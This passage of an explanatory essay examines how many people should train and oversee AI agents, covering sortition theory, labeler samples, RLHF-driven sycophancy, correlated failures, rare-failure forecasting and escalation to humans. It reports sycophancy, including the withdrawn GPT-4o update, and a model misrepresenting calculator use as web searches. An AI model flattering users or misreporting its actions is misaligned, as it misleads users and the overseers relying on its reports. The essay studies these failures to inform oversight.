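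In tests on survey data from Austria and the United States, the panels' average results quickly approached the best possible as the panels grew toward 40 members. But the researchers didn't have people's opinions on any real decision, so they assumed that people who shared features such as sex, race and education would want similar things.

Averages can also hide an unlucky draw. If 10 of 1,000 customers like one option and the other 990 like another, a panel of ten could consist of exactly those 10. Its choice would be 99 times as bad as the best one, because 990 customers would miss out on the option they like instead of 10. Ebadian and Micha's method makes this much less likely by dividing the population into groups of similar people and drawing from each group, while still giving everyone the same chance of selection. For a version of the method, Caragiannis and colleagues proved that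 no panel of three or more can choose an option over 127 times as bad as the best one. That is a weak guarantee, but it doesn't get weaker as the population grows. The method needs information about everyone in the population, which a store may not have.

In *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*, Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025) prove several results that don't depend on the size of the population. In the distance model, the chance that a panel picks an option far from the best one falls exponentially as the panel grows, even with infinitely many options. When the panel divides a budget among projects, the number of people needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of projects. A store would face a similar problem if it asked people to choose several settings for its agent, such as reply length, bluntness and the largest credit it may offer.

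### Do labelers resemble a random panel?

The theorems assume that everyone affected has the same chance of selection, but companies usually choose labelers from people who apply. Ebadian and Micha note that highly educated people are usually more willing to join decision panels, so a pool of volunteers rarely matches the population. For InstructGPT, OpenAI moved further from a random sample by screening applicants partly for agreement with its researchers.

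Even a deliberate effort to recruit broadly can leave a sample skewed. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) drew its participants from Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Its British and American samples were selected to match each country's census by age, gender and ethnicity, but some skew remained. Outside those two countries, Prolific's workers were mostly in Europe and North America, so the researchers ran separate studies in 33 countries with quotas for each region. The full sample still leaned toward White, Western and educated people, and everyone in it spoke English.

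Another assumption is that the panel chooses from a defined set of options. Labelers usually see a few replies to one ticket, which may not include the one they would want, and they never vote on the agent's whole policy. The agent also has to handle thousands of kinds of ticket. If the losses from its decisions simply add up, one panel could settle them all with the same expected guarantee, but its members would have to consider every kind of ticket together. In ordinary labeling, often only one person judges each comparison. That person is a panel of one for that ticket, and the weaker guarantee for a panel of one would apply only if the labeler were a random member of the population.

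The panel must also decide well. Brustle and colleagues doubt that a real panel would always find the option with the lowest total cost to its members, since it may run out of time or its members may misstate what they want. They also note that this option may be unfair to some members, so their budget results allow for imperfect decisions. If a panel's choice costs its members up to 50% more than the best one, the population's expected cost can be up to about 50% too high. A larger panel reduces the sampling error but not this loss.

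Labelers usually don't deliberate, and a reward model combines their choices. In the earlier 60/40 example, polling ten times as many people would have confirmed the split but not shown how much more the minority had at stake.

### When a small group picks a model for everyone

The PRISM study tested how the size of a group affects a choice it makes for everyone else. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries described themselves and their values in a survey, and 1,396 of them then talked to chatbots. Each was asked to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models, drawn from a set of 21, answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100, then continued with the highest-rated model. This produced 8,011 conversations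 and 68,371 rated replies.

Kirk and colleagues first checked how stable the model ranking would be with fewer people. With 100 participants, each pair of models was compared only about 14 times, and several of the top ten models had similar chances of coming out ahead. With 10 participants, each pair was compared about once, and almost any model could rank highly.

They then simulated having a small group choose a model for the whole census-matched American sample. They repeatedly drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the sample at random and took the model each group rated highest on average as its choice. They measured how well that model suited the whole sample by its average rating and by how often people chose it when they saw it. For comparison, they drew groups of 100 from only the men, only the White participants, or only those aged 45 and over.

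Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited the population badly. For any level of population satisfaction, a model chosen by 10 people was generally at least as likely to fall short as one chosen by 100. Models chosen by groups of 100 men also suited the population less well than models chosen by groups of 100 drawn from everyone.

More surprisingly, groups of 100 White people seemed to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than mixed groups did, but worse for people who weren't White. This may be because White participants were the majority, so an all-White group identified the majority's favorite more reliably. A developer who looked only at the overall average would have concluded that leaving out minorities improved the choices.

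When people saw the most popular model beside other models, usually three, they chose it 45% of the time. Random choice among four would give 25%, but people still preferred one of the others more than half the time. With all 21 models to choose from, its share could only have been lower. A larger group can identify the most popular model more reliably, but it can't make people choose that model more often.

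Kirk and colleagues didn't train any models, so their experiment is a substitute for the one a developer would most want to see, in which groups of different sizes each train their own. The models also differed in general quality, so some of the harm from small groups probably came from picking a model that was worse overall rather than from imposing unusual values. And people talked about different things, so if men's groups chose badly for women, the study can't show whether the reason was different tastes or different topics. The British results were similar, which makes it less likely that the main pattern was a quirk of one sample.

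### How many people should judge each item

After training a model, developers also need people to check whether it suits its users. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated such checks using patterns from real ratings of offensive and toxic posts. They created one artificial model that matched human ratings as closely as possible and another with a small added error, then looked at how much data was needed to reliably identify the better one.

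In a simulation, five to ten ratings per item were often too few. When the measure was the average gap between a model's ratings and people's, a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item. For a fixed budget, having more people judge fewer items was often better. But the simulation treated every rating as if it came from a new person, when most raters judge many items.

Pandita and colleagues removed that simplification by resampling real raters along with their habits. In DICES, where the same people judged every conversation, they compared sampling that kept each rater's judgments together across conversations with sampling that didn't. The table shows the results for the average-gap measure when 30% of the worse model's ratings were altered. It lists the number of raters that gave the clearest result at the smallest sufficient budget.

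| Dataset | Raters per item, ignoring who rated what | Raters per item, tracking individuals | Total ratings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES conversations | 40 | 100 | 1,000 in both cases |
| Toxic comments | 9 | 20 | rose from 500 to 1,000 |

For some other measures on the toxic comments, tracking individuals raised the total from 500 ratings to 2,500. The formula for effective sample size predicts this increase, since ratings from the same person are partly redundant. The largest number the researchers tried was 100, so a larger one might have worked better.

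Not every test needs so many people per item. When Pandita and colleagues reduced each toxic comment's ratings to the most common label and counted how often a model matched it, using more comments with one rater each worked best. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise found that rating many documents once ranked systems more consistently than rating half as many twice, but it had only three ratings per document, so it couldn't test numbers near 40. The disagreement also reflects different goals. A store should spend its money on more tickets to find out which of two refund agents is better overall, but it needs many people to judge the same refusal to learn how customers divide over it.

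### Errors that more people repeat

These calculations account for chance differences between a sample and the population it comes from, but not for drawing from the wrong population. Suppose half of all customers would accept a certain refusal, but 55% of the people who sign up for labeling work would. Adding more of these workers brings the estimate closer to 55%, which is still 5 points off. A random sample of 100 customers also has a typical error of 5 points, so even a million workers from the labeling site would give an estimate no more accurate than one from those 100 customers. If the gap were 10 points, the estimate would be no more accurate than one from 25 random customers.

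A store can partly correct such a gap by giving more weight to the kinds of people it has too few of, such as those without degrees. That won't help if the people who do this work differ from others in patience or some other unmeasured trait.

Labels from different people also become correlated when the labelers share a source of error, such as a misleading instruction they all read. Lee considers the case in which all judgments belong to one group with correlation ρ, where the effective sample size can't exceed 1/ρ. A correlation of only 0.001 across the whole team would limit the effective sample size to 1,000, however many people joined.

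The best-studied bias that people share is a preference for replies that agree with them, which can make a model sycophantic. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analyzed the human preferences that Anthropic had collected for training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia report in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after the analysis accounted for truthfulness and other qualities. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that training AI to score well on models of those preferences sometimes made its answers less truthful.

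Shapira and colleagues analyzed how this preference gets from the labels into the model. Suppose a customer wrongly believes that the store accepts returns for 90 days, and labelers prefer a reply that agrees with her over one that corrects her 55% of the time. Under the formula for reward models, the agreeable reply then scores ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points, higher. If the model at first gives each reply half the time, training with a weak penalty for change (β = 0.1, as in the earlier examples) makes it agree 88% of the time. A model that knew the policy well and agreed only 1% of the time before training would agree about 7% of the time afterward.

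The analysis assumes unlimited preference data, so the bias can't come from having too few labels. Forty labelers might miss a 55% preference by chance, but 4,000 would show it clearly, and the reward model would learn it more precisely.

Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on about 30–40% of the questions. They then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more replies made agreement more common on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher on average, and less common on the rest. This is good evidence that a reward model's bias toward agreement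 changes behavior, but weaker evidence that labelers caused the bias, because the experiment didn't trace the scores to particular labels and reward models also inherit preferences from their base models.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can eliminate the problem, because a choice between two replies doesn't record why the labeler preferred one. That seems right for more data of the same kind. But Shapira and colleagues' analysis gives no reason to think comparisons must reward agreement. If labelers checked the store's policy and chose the correction 55% of the time, the same training would reduce agreement from 50% to 12%.

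In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The company said the update had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. ChatGPT had far more users than any company has labelers, so a shortage of people did not cause the flattery.

The choice of judges may matter more than their number. A labeler might favor agreement because it seems kinder, or because she shares the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suggest that mistaken agreement will be more common when people judge replies to their own messages, though they haven't tested this. Separate judges would help with shared mistakes but not with the wish to be kind. Shapira and colleagues also propose subtracting a penalty from replies that agree with a false belief. In the returns example, a penalty of 0.2 points would cancel the lead and keep agreement at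 its original 50%, which would still leave half of these customers with the wrong answer. To apply the penalty, the store would have to know which beliefs are false, which it could learn from one employee who looks up the return policy but not from a thousand customers who all believe in the 90-day rule.

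## What changes when one learned behavior runs in many copies

If a refund agent learns to agree when customers wrongly claim that the store accepts returns for 90 days, every copy will tend to agree. Human workers make mistakes too, but they don't usually all start making the same one at the same time.

### A thousand workers and a thousand copies

Suppose a company trains 1,000 support workers separately, and each has a 1% chance of picking up a flaw such as paying out whenever a customer mentions a lawyer. Another company runs 1,000 copies of one policy, and that policy has a 1% chance of having the same flaw. Both companies can expect 10 flawed agents on average. With N agents and a flaw probability p, the standard deviation is √(Np(1 − p)) for separate workers and N√(p(1 − p)) for copies.

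| | Separate workers | Copies of one policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of flawed agents | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | about 3 | about 100 |
| Chance that none is flawed | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that all are flawed | practically zero | 1% |

Real teams are in between, because workers who learn from the same manual share some of its faults. If the correlation between any two workers is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (N − 1)ρ, the same factor that makes repeated labels from one person less valuable. A correlation of 0.01 would raise the workers' standard deviation from 3 to about 10, and 0.1 would raise it to about 32.

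Hiring more demonstrators may make a flaw less likely, but either all the copies would have it or none would. If a larger group cut the policy's chance of the flaw from 1% to 0.1%, the average number of flawed agents would fall to one, but the company would still face a 0.1% chance of having 1,000. A single contributor who deliberately tampered with the training data could also affect every copy.

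A flaw shared by many agents matters most when harm grows faster than the number of flawed agents. A finance department that can recover the money from ten bad refunds a day may be unable to do so for a thousand.

Copies also have advantages. One thorough test of the policy covers all 1,000 copies, and one fix reaches them all. A shared flaw also shows up sooner. Suppose a flawed worker or copy handles 100 tickets a day and makes one wrongful payment per 10,000 tickets. Ten flawed workers would together make one every ten days, and 10 in total if the company corrects each worker after their first wrongful payment. A thousand flawed copies would make 10 a day, or 140 if the fix takes two weeks. But there is only a 1% chance that the copies are flawed, so the expected total is 1.4.

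By this calculation, copies do less harm on average if the fix takes less than 100 days, although their worst case is much worse. The calculation assumes that someone recognizes the first wrongful payment as a mistake and that the fix works.

### Situations too rare to demonstrate

Ten thousand randomly chosen demonstrations have about a 90% chance of missing a situation that occurs once in 100,000 uses. If people use the agent 100 million times a day, it will meet that situation about 1,000 times a day. The company would need about 300,000 random demonstrations for a 95% chance of including it at least once.

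Human workers don't encounter such situations in training either. A worker who handles 20,000 tickets a year would meet this one about once every five years. Her mistake would affect one customer, but the same mistake in a policy could affect a thousand customers a day.

Ordinary testing has the same limit. An agent that handles 10,000 random test tickets without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 3 in 10,000, since an agent with that rate would pass the test about 5% of the time. At 100 million uses a day, that rate would mean 30,000 failures a day.

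### Forecasting rare behavior from small tests

A small test can reveal more if it measures how close each query came to causing a failure. Jones and colleagues use the chance that a query produces a particular bad behavior on one try, which they call its elicitation probability, p. Their forecast works as follows:

1. Measure p for each query in the test.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
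3. Take the ten highest scores, and plot each one against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to rarer queries, such as the worst one in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. If the line holds, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 0.01% chance of causing the behavior, and the worst in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. Then −ln p has fallen to three quarters of its earlier value, and the forecast is that it will fall to three quarters again with each further tenfold increase.

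| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Its chance of causing the behavior | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% | test |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% | test |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% | forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. Some misses were very large, since the average error across the main experiments was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the scores follow a bell curve.

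Researchers have also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all queries. That chance can be high even if no single query is especially dangerous. A million independent queries, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, have about a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

These forecasts are useful as rough warnings, but they extended at most a thousandfold beyond the test, and going from 1,000 test queries to 100 million uses would be a 100,000-fold extension. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as those in the test. An attacker who adapts to the agent's replies would break that assumption.

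OpenAI has tested a more direct method. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. When a rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming rates would stay the same.

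The simulation's largest error for that model involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences between the simulated and real environments. They also warn that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million, since it has only about a 10% chance of including one.

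Newer methods make rare failures more common, then correct for the increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples replies from deliberately unsafe versions of a model. If an unsafe version gives a particular harmful reply 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one thousandth.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search for rare behavior in stages. For example, they might find the worst tenth of a set of prompts, then search near those for the worst tenth again. After four stages, they would reach behavior with a probability of 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. With as few as 200 tries, they could estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive text. But their prompts were artificial, and they caution that the results don't show how often users would see such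 behavior.

### Different models with the same faults

A store could reduce the all-or-nothing risk by running two separately trained policies, each on half of its tickets. If each has an independent 1% chance of the flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 0.01%, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises to about 2%. The benefit depends on whether the flaws are independent.

Researchers call widespread reliance on the same algorithm "algorithmic monoculture". Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can lead to worse decisions overall even when the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces. Suppose two stores are hiring from the same three applicants, one of whom is good, and each store is equally likely to choose first. A human interviewer ranks the good applicant first 50% of the time, second 25% and third 25%. An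 algorithm ranks that applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. Interviewers at different stores judge independently, but the algorithm gives both stores the same ranking.

| Who ranks the applicants | Each store's chance of hiring the good applicant | Chance that either store does |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewers at both stores | 40.6% | 81.3% |
| The algorithm at one, an interviewer at the other | 47.5% with the algorithm, 37.5% with the interviewer | 85% |
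| The algorithm at both stores | 40% | 80% |

Each store does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. But when both use it, each ends up slightly worse off than if both had kept their interviewers, because the store that chooses second no longer gets an independent opinion.

The loss in this example is small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a broader hiring model and similarly finds no grave risk to overall welfare in that market. Other theorists argue that monoculture can even benefit applicants on average, because those who get offers have more to choose from. But an average can hide the harm to someone whom every employer rejects for the same bad reason.

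Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models to measure how often they make the same mistakes. In one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. In another set, which covered more models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

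Shared training doesn't explain all of this, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too. Even so, using agents from two companies probably protects a store less than the 0.01% figure suggests. Better models will make fewer errors, but they may not solve this problem.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers ranked applicants randomly and independently, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the employers used one model, they would all reject the same 75%.

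Shared mistakes are also a problem when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers it would have given too. If a store has one company's model review another company's refund agent, the reviewer may miss mistakes that both models make.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even stronger correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Those figures probably overstate how much the models share a bias. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who sensibly give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will always be wrong by the same amount in the same direction. Some of the outcomes may also have been in the models' training data.

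### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a faulty GPT-4o update that the company began releasing to ChatGPT's users on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished releasing the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had realized that the model was flattering users, reinforcing their doubts and anger, and encouraging impulsive actions. That night, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

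The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including the new reward for thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably increased sycophancy further, because users, like labelers, sometimes favor agreeable answers.

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. So a few experts had noticed a problem that didn't show up in the users' ratings, although they hadn't identified it as sycophancy.

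### Faults across a fleet of driverless cars

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, runs shared driving software on its whole fleet, and several recalls show that one fault in it can affect thousands of cars. Waymo described its school-bus, flood and construction-zone faults in three reports to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator: *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo estimated in each that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) covers a more recent recall over closed freeway lanes.

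| Recall | Vehicles | What happened | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | cars stopped for a bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing | updated every car between November 5 and 17 |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | one empty car slowed for deep water but did not stop | restricted the whole fleet the same day |
| Freeway construction zones, July 2026 | 3,871 | six incidents in Phoenix in April, and seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18 | restricted freeway driving, then updated every car between June 16 and 29 |
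| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | eleven incidents between October 1 and November 9 | stopped freeway driving while working on a fix |

A software update caused the school-bus fault. Waymo's cars already had a feature that made them move when they were blocking a bus. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users will do, and afterward the system sometimes wrongly classified a car as blocking a stopped school bus. As with GPT-4o, the change interacted badly with another part of the system.

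The report doesn't specify whether the prediction method was a trained model or ordinary code. In the flood and freeway cases, the cars responded wrongly to a hazard, gave it too little priority or failed to recognize it, but the reports don't trace these faults to a particular change. None of the reports lists human feedback or a shortage of demonstrators as a cause. The recalls are therefore evidence of what happens when many machines share a fault, but they don't show how many people should train them.

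The flood case shows the advantage of sharing. One car's mistake led to new restrictions for 3,791 vehicles on the same day, whereas a human taxi driver's bad experience would do little to protect other drivers' passengers.

The other cases show that a fix may reach every car without solving the problem. In November 2026, US regulators began investigating whether the school-bus update had worked. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo's cars also entered closed freeway lanes again after the June update. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that California barred the cars from its freeways on November 11 after three of them drove into one construction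 zone, "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to state officials.

A fleet can be safer than human drivers on average and still have many cars make the same mistake on the same day. The school-bus fault and the closed-lane incidents don't prove that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. No one reported a collision from either, and Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than people do.

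### What staged release can catch

In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to a small share of users or vehicles, watches for problems, and then expands. Suppose an agent is used 100 million times a day, and the company first runs the new version for 1% of those uses for a week. The new version will handle 7 million uses in that time.

| How often the fault occurs | Expected cases in the trial week | Chance of at least one case | Cases per day after full release |
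|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100,000 uses | 70 | almost 100% | 1,000 |
| Once in 10 million | 0.7 | 50% | 10 |
| Once in a billion | 0.007 | 0.7% | 0.1 |

The trial would almost certainly include the one-in-100,000 situation that 10,000 demonstrations would probably miss, and it would limit the harm to about 10 cases a day instead of 1,000. If reviewers recognized only one case in ten, they would still have a 99.9% chance of noticing the fault within the week. But the trial could easily miss a fault that occurs once in 10 million uses, which may be too often if the fault causes a disaster.

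Even a common fault can get through a trial if the company measures the wrong thing. The fault in OpenAI's GPT-4o update was present in its small trial, but OpenAI took users' approval of it as a good sign. A trial also has to include the conditions that trigger a fault. Waymo expands by testing on closed courses and then in phases on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), but its cars still failed in freeway construction zones. The release that caused the school-bus fault was dated August 20 and went to most cars in mid-September. The first known incident was on September 22, so any earlier use of the release had not revealed the problem.

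A store that tries out a refund agent in March won't see how it handles Christmas returns. Customers who volunteer for a trial may also be more patient than other customers. Some problems appear only at full scale, such as too many agents asking the same few people for help.

Releasing a fix in stages also has a drawback, because the old fault continues in copies that haven't been updated. Waymo's school-bus update took 12 days to reach every car, and police issued the last of 12 related citations three days before it finished. A developer can reduce the harm by restricting every copy immediately and releasing the new behavior gradually. If a refund agent starts paying out too much, the store could start having staff approve all its refunds that afternoon, then test a retrained agent on a few tickets before using it more widely. Some customers would wait longer for their money, but the restriction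 is less likely than retraining to introduce a new fault.

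## Letting many running agents ask a few people for help

Having staff approve every refund is safe but slow. A store could instead let the agent decide most tickets and ask a person about the rest. A small group could then keep correcting the agent after release, including in situations no demonstrator thought to record. This works only if the agent asks about the right tickets and somebody is free to answer.

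### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

DAgger and similar methods assume that developers can run a task again and again, but a salesperson can't restart a relationship with a client. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a learner for work without restarts. It starts with no training and learns on the job:

1. List many possible models of the demonstrator. Each one gives a probability for every action in every situation, and each has a starting weight.
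2. Whenever the demonstrator acts, update the weights by Bayes' rule, so that models that made her action more probable gain weight.
3. Rank the models by weight. Keep a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose.
4. For each action, find the lowest probability that any kept model gives it. The agent takes the action with that probability.
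5. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 100%. With the remaining probability, the agent asks, and the demonstrator chooses the action.

Suppose a refund agent has kept two models of a support worker, and can either escalate a ticket or offer a credit.

| Ticket | Model A: escalate, credit | Model B: escalate, credit | Agent escalates | Agent offers credit | Agent asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
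| Ordinary | 90%, 10% | 80%, 20% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Unusual | 90%, 10% | 10%, 90% | 10% | 10% | 80% |

The agent asks for help when its models disagree, not when the decision is close. If both models gave each action 50%, the agent would choose at random and never ask. So if a store's workers were evenly split over a kind of refund, the agent would copy that split without alerting anyone.

Cohen and colleagues illustrated the method with a simulated travel agency that recommends restaurants to three clients. A client quits if the recommendations clearly don't follow the pattern that client wants. One employee knows the clients' tastes, and the learner began with about half a million models of her. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked her for a recommendation an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Only three steps in eight called for a recommendation, so she made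 about 4% of them.

### What the guarantees promise and assume

Let q be the probability of asking at a given step, A the number of possible actions, and w the starting weight of the model that matches the real demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues proved that

expected sum of q³ over all steps ≤ S, where S = A × (24/w + 12)/α³

The sum is finite even over an endless task, so the agent must ask less and less often, though it may never stop completely. But the limit is extremely loose. If all the models in the restaurant example start with equal weight, S is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to give a useful idea of how soon requests will taper off.

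A second result limits the chance of a disaster. Suppose an event would have probability p over t steps if the demonstrator made every decision. The probability that it happens with the agent in charge, while the true model stays among those kept, is at most

t²S/[27 × (ln x − ln ln(1 + x))³], where x = (t²S/27p)^(1/3)

This limit goes to zero as p does, but very slowly. Even with two actions, 100 steps, w = 0.5 and α = 0.05, it is below 100% only if p is less than about 10⁻⁹²⁰.

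The rule for choosing actions helps explain why the method is safe. The agent gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it, so while the true model is one of them, the agent is never more likely to choose an action by itself than the demonstrator would be. If the agent asks for help with probability q, the action's total probability, including the times she chooses it, is at most (1 + q) times her probability. If q is at most 1% at each of 100 steps, an event that she would cause once in a million tasks has a probability of at most 1.01¹⁰⁰ in a million, or about 2.7 in a million.

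All this requires the true demonstrator to be among the models, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic. The chance that the learner ever drops the true model is at most α/w, so α should be far below w. But designers don't know w, and a smaller α means more questions. The results about events also assume that the world responds to an action the same way whoever chose it. Considering every possible program as a model would take unlimited computing. Allowing only programs that run in time proportional to their input makes the method computable in principle, but still far too slow for a real support desk.

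### How working systems decide when to ask

Practical systems use rougher signs of uncertainty. One common method trains several networks on different parts of the data and has the agent ask for help when their outputs differ, much as Cohen's learner does when its models disagree. Other methods estimate how unfamiliar the situation is or how likely the agent is to fail. Because the agent calls for help itself, nobody has to watch it all the time.

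With many agents, someone must also decide which to help first. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) gave each robot a priority score and sent free supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. Their own version put stuck robots first, then uncertain ones, then those likely to get stuck soon. Early in training, however, it left stuck robots waiting so that supervisors could spend their time demonstrating. All the robots shared one policy, which trained on everything the supervisors did.

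The main experiments used 100 simulated robots, supervised by 10 trained programs instead of people. The new method got up to 8.8 times as much successful work per unit of supervisor time as the alternatives. Hoque and colleagues then tested what each policy had learned by running it without further demonstrations. The table shows how many tasks the robots completed.

| Task | Random allocation | Most uncertain first | New method | Supervisor program |
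|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 746 | 618 | 771 | 894 |
| Four-legged walking | 207 | 257 | 257 | 293 |
| Handling a cube | 7,360 | 3,032 | 6,033 | 21,609 |

Random allocation did surprisingly well, and it produced the best policy on the hardest task. Perhaps it helped to have supervisors demonstrate in situations where the robots had shown no sign of needing help.

The researchers also varied the number of supervisors from 1 to 50. In the walking tasks, one supervisor spent all its time resetting fallen robots and still fell behind, while 50 did little better than 25. In a smaller test with four real robot arms and two people, the new method did only slightly better, partly because people often chose arbitrarily between two equally good pushes, which made the robots uncertain even when they didn't need help.

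Later systems reduced the human work further. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compared each robot's run so far with all the expert demonstrations. If the run differed too much from even the closest one, the robot joined a queue for an idle operator. After two rounds of retraining, the share of work that needed human intervention had fallen by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for a method that required constant watching. The failure detector's accuracy averaged nearly 95% over four tasks, but in a separate comparison on hanging up a mug, it caught only 78% of failures and raised false alarms in about 18% of successful runs.

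In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), people stopped demonstrating after the initial training. They only marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene. The training method took the moments before each failure, found similar moments in successful runs, and trained the shared policy more heavily on what the robots had done in those successful moments. With 96 robots, success at packaging phones rose from 95 to 118 out of 120 trials. Marking success or failure suits this task because anyone can see whether the phone is in the box, but labelers would disagree again if they had to judge whether refusing a refund was fair.

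### How many people need to be on duty

Suppose a company runs 3,000 refund agents, and each asks for help once every two hours. That makes 25 requests a minute, so if each request takes a minute to answer, 25 people are busy on average. Keeping 25 people on duty day and night would take about 105 full-time employees. They would answer 36,000 requests a day, more than the total number of prompts that InstructGPT's contractors ranked, so whoever answers the requests can greatly influence later training.

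Twenty-five people would not be enough, because requests arrive unevenly and people who are idle in quiet periods can't work on requests that haven't arrived yet. With 26 people on duty, by the standard queueing formula for independent requests that vary in length, 78% of requests would wait, and the average wait across all requests would be about 47 seconds. With 30 people, 25% would wait, and the average would fall to 3 seconds.

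A few spare people help little when one problem triggers many requests at once. If the payment system fails and all 3,000 agents ask at the same time whether a refund went through, 25 people need two hours to clear the queue, and 30 people need 100 minutes. Clearing it in five minutes would take 600 people.

Driverless cars provide a partial check on these numbers. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The workers advise the cars but don't steer them. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo told Congress it had never used remote driving for driving tasks.

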